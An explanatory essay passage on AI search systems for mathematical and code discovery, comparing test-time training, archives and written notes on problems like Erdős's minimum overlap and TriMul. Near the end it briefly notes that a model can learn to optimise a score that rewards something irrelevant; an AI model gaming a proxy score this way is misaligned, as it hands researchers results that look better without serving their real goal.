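One of these problems is Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955. The whole numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two sets of equal size, and every number in the second set is subtracted from every number in the first. The aim is to choose the sets so that the most common difference appears as few times as possible. For n = 2, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different differences, so the lowest possible count is 1, or 0.5 times n.

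For very large n, the lowest count approaches a constant times n. Nobody knows the constant exactly, but mathematicians had shown that it lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. A suitable step function is enough to lower the upper limit. The function is a list of heights describing how densely the first set fills each stretch of numbers, and a computer can use the list to calculate the limit it proves.

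AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for such objects by improving the programs that produce them. People supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is the verifier. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some earlier programs from an archive and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to one of the programs.
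3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
4. The system adds the new program to the archive and drops others when the archive is full.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the evaluator determining which ones survive. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), some can survive without a high score because the system also maintains variety in features such as length and complexity, which helps stop the search from settling on one idea too early.

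AlphaEvolve doesn't change its language model's weights during a search. It keeps what it has learned in an archive and shows the model only a small sample at a time, so the context stays short however long the search runs. With this method, it lowered the upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem to 0.380924.

### Training on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model in such a search is like a student who keeps guessing at an assignment but never absorbs the ideas behind it. The paper's method, TTT-Discover, keeps the archive and also trains the model on its own attempts. In each of 50 steps, the program picks eight solutions from the archive and the model tries 64 times to improve each one. The evaluator scores all 512 attempts, and reinforcement learning then updates an adapter to make attempts like the best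 ones more likely. A full run contains 25,600 attempts and costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score. That suits a model that will serve many people, but a search for a record needs only one excellent solution and can discard the rest. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

$$J = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

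where R is the score of an attempt, the E takes the average over attempts, and β controls how much more the high scores count.

Suppose a cautious model always scores 0.6, while a risky one has a 1% chance of scoring 1.0 on each attempt and otherwise scores 0.5. The cautious model has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.505. But with β = 20, J is 12 for the cautious model and about 15.4 for the risky one, so this objective favours the risky model. In 512 attempts, the risky model has a 99% chance of scoring 1.0 at least once.

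The program adjusts β as it goes, because a high value makes training unstable early on and a low one leaves too little to learn from later, when improvements are small. It chooses starting solutions by rating each on the best result that came from it, not the average, and adding a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

TTT-Discover lowered the limit in Erdős's problem to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. In TriMul, a competition to write fast code for a calculation used in protein folding, TTT-Discover's code took 1,161 microseconds on one kind of graphics chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. TTT-Discover would also have won two past programming contests, and it set a record for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells.

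Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried, including the failures. The method only matched the best known result for circle packing, which involves fitting circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It fell short on one of two inequalities about functions combined with themselves, and did not beat the best human code in a second competition.

They define a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the best one known. This definition covers only research of grade (a), and a solution can meet it without containing a new idea. The TriMul organisers judged that the winning code used a similar strategy to the best human entries but carried it out better.

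### Equal numbers of attempts

These records do not by themselves show that changing the weights helped, because 25,600 attempts might have been enough. In Erdős's problem, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380906 with that many independent attempts, fixed weights and no archive, which also beats AlphaEvolve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore ran several versions of their method on TriMul with the same number of attempts. These are the running times of the best code each version found, by the team's own timing:

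| Weights | Each attempt starts from | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The original slow code | 5,352 |
| Trained for the best average | The original slow code | 5,329 |
| Trained for the best single result | The original slow code | 5,274 |
| Fixed | A solution in the archive | 2,061 |
| Trained for the best average | A solution in the archive | 1,986 |
| Trained for the best single result | A solution in the archive | 1,203 |

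The archive made the largest difference. Without it, training the weights reduced the time by less than 2%, probably because the model had only poor attempts to learn from. With the archive, training for the best single result cut the time by a further 42%, and only this version beat the best human entry. Training for the best average hardly helped.

This is good evidence that learning can improve a search, but it comes from one problem, apparently with one run per version. The team also acknowledges that more tuning might have improved the other versions.

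In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with three runs per version. They used a model with 8 billion weights and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Mirtaheri and colleagues later used. Training gave a better average result on all four problems, even though the fixed-weight runs got about 50% more attempts. For circle packing, the averages were 2.63598 with training and 2.63595 without.

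A model with 1.5 billion weights gained much more from training. It averaged 2.35 on circle packing, compared with 2.10 for fixed-weight runs that had three times as many attempts. Some of the training may therefore have given the small model abilities that a larger one already has. As on TriMul, training helped little without the archive. When every attempt started from the original program, the trained model did worse than a fixed-weight search that reused earlier programs.

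*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) reran both methods and several fixed-weight searches, with three runs each and a nominal 25,600 attempts. With a model of 8 billion weights, TTT-Discover averaged better than every fixed-weight search on all six mathematical problems. But on the gene-activity task SimpleTES, a fixed-weight search, did better, scoring 0.712 against 0.647 on one of the two data sets. With 14 billion weights, TTT-Discover did better than SimpleTES on that task, but ThetaEvolve did worse than every fixed-weight search on four of the six mathematical problems, so training can also make a search worse.

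Many of these differences are tiny. On Erdős's problem, TTT-Discover averaged 0.380995 with the smaller model, only 0.000007 better than the best fixed-weight search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported 0.380932 for the same model, so the rerun differed from the original result by nine times as much as it differed from the fixed-weight search. Feng and colleagues do not report how much their runs varied, which makes such small leads hard to interpret.

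Their own method adds a "curiosity" bonus, because training towards the best score may lead the model to abandon an unpromising direction too soon. A second network predicts how the model's internal values will change with each token, and training rewards unexpected changes at points where the model did not pick its most likely token. The bonus improved TTT-Discover's average on five of the six mathematical problems. The programs also became more varied in length and characters used, but this does not show that the ideas behind them became more varied.

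### Written lessons instead of new weights

Training also takes extra computation, so two searches with the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of it. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the archives and search rules of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve but replaced the training with external memory. Every few steps, the model, whose weights stay fixed, reviews its attempts and updates two sets of notes, one with lessons about writing code that works and one with strategies that raised a score and when to use them. For half of the new attempts, the model adapts one of these strategies to the program it is trying to improve.

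The table shows some of the best scores. The autocorrelation problems concern functions combined with themselves, and the determinant problem involves a 29-by-29 grid of 1s and −1s.

| Problem | Better if | Archive only | Archive and training | Archive and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation | Lower | 1.50597 | 1.50287 | 1.50275 |
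| Second autocorrelation | Higher | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9608 |
| Third autocorrelation | Lower | 1.5193 | 1.4930 | 1.4642 |
| Determinant | Higher | 0.5711 | 0.5764 | 0.5799 |

The first three rows are for gpt-oss-120b and the others for a model with 8 billion weights. Training beat the plain archive in seven of the nine combinations of problem, model and search method, and notes beat training in all nine. In the three cases where the team measured computation, the version with notes used about a sixth as much as training, including what it took to write and read the notes. With the same amount of computation, a fixed-weight search could therefore run much longer.

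The comparison is imperfect because Liu and colleagues copied the training scores from the original papers instead of rerunning those experiments, and they used extra model calls to manage the notes. Some of the leads are no larger than the differences between reruns. However, training should have had an advantage on the ThetaEvolve problems, because its copied scores were the best of three runs and the version with notes was run only once.

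Using training and notes together did not help. On the second autocorrelation problem with an 8-billion-weight model, the score was 0.9492 with notes alone. With both, it was 0.9441, about the same as with neither. Mirtaheri and colleagues had found a small benefit from combining reinforcement learning with past attempts in context. One possible explanation is that the model being trained here also had to write the notes, and training it to produce high-scoring programs may have made it worse at writing them.

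These results count against the accumulation premise for searches of this length. The fixed-weight model improved as lessons accumulated, and it matched or beat a model that learned by changing its weights. Notes may work so well here because the lessons are easy to put into words and each new program gets a score almost immediately.

### What remains when the run ends

A researcher who solves a problem usually learns something that helps with the next one. TTT-Discover does not aim for this, since its weights need to work only for the problem at hand. Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that most methods of this kind train for a single task and then reset the model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* calls its method a form of continual learning, but it is a very limited form if the learning is lost when the adapter is discarded.

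The solutions do remain useful after the search. TTT-Discover developed its TriMul code by timing programs on one kind of chip, and the code also beat the best human entries on three other kinds. Later searches can build on an old solution too. Wang and colleagues started one ThetaEvolve run from AlphaEvolve's best function for the first autocorrelation problem and improved its score from 1.50317 to about 1.50313, but the resulting function was almost the same. TTT-Discover started from scratch and found a very different function that scored 1.50287, so starting from an old solution can also keep a search close to old ideas.

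Some evidence suggests that weights trained on one problem can help with another. Wang and colleagues trained their smallest model on circle packing for 150 steps, fixed its weights and gave it problems it had not trained on. On average it did much better than the original model, and it often matched models trained on those problems, so it had apparently learned something general about improving programs.

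It is less clear what the model learned. It probably learned more than the format for edits, because rewarding it only for correctly formatted edits did not help in a separate test. But all these problems involve writing a program that adjusts numbers to raise a score. The model may have become better at writing such programs, which is a useful skill for a small model, without learning a new mathematical concept.

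*Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) attempts transfer on a larger scale by training small models, called Finch, on records of searches across 371 optimisation tasks. *HarnessTTT* (2026) describes this as spreading the work of learning across tasks. The training happens before the model starts on a new problem, so it resembles a developer's regular retraining more than a researcher's learning on the job.

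Fixed-weight searches often also start from scratch. SimpleTES carries nothing from one run to the next, according to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), and even within a run its parallel searches keep separate histories. The comparisons so far therefore show which method searches better in a single run, but not which would build up more knowledge over many runs.

A series of related problems, such as packing 26 circles, then 27, and so on, would test whether solving one problem makes the next easier. If a model that kept its trained weights needed fewer attempts on each successive problem, while one that kept only its notes did not, that would support the accumulation premise. Wang and colleagues suggest training on several variants of a problem at once, but that would not test this.

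### When scores are slow or missing

All these searches need a score that distinguishes slightly better attempts from slightly worse ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their method cannot yet handle problems where attempts are scored only as right or wrong, or where most attempts score zero. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a proof at each attempt. In 25,600 attempts, it would have a 77% chance of finding none, and since every failure scores zero, training would have no basis for favouring one attempt over another. The model could start learning from the scores only after its first success, which would already have solved the problem.

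AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trains on easier versions of the theorem it is trying to prove. A language model writes these versions, and Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs. The method depends on finding easier problems whose solutions help with the hard one, which may be difficult when nobody knows what kind of idea the hard one needs.

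Slow experiments are another problem, because a run of 25,600 attempts at an hour each would take almost three years unless many ran at the same time. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) aims to learn from far fewer attempts by dividing the work between two models. An adviser proposes ideas, judges whether they are new and chooses which to test, while a stronger model with fixed weights writes the code. Only the adviser learns, so its training depends less on whether it can turn a good idea into working code.

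Early in the search, training compares each idea with the others in its group. Later, when most candidates are close variants of one another, it rewards ideas that improve the best few results. Yan and colleagues report that this method beat a leading fixed-weight search on three tasks: balancing work between processors, recommending items to users and predicting how well altered proteins function. The adviser does something close to forming the hunches that Lee thinks fixed-weight models cannot build up. The result therefore gives his view some support, although the tasks still had automatic scores.

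Another option is to use a statistical model to predict the result of a test that would take many resources to run. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), this model also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The most successful search rule tested there chose candidates with the best predictions, but also devoted part of the search to kinds of program for which the predictions were highly uncertain. Real experiments are still needed to correct the model, since the search can otherwise favor candidates that the model wrongly rates highly.

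Even a fast and precise score can measure the wrong thing. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed TTT-Discover's gene-activity result, warned that better scores on such tasks may not lead to new biological insights. If a score rewards something irrelevant, a model can learn to optimize for that, whether it learns by updating its weights or by keeping notes.

Choosing a good score can take a lot of research. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out what to reward, and which unstated constraints to add, before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. If a problem has no score, a person or another model has to judge the ideas, and the model judges in Zahn and colleagues' experiments had trouble telling real connections from merely plausible ones.
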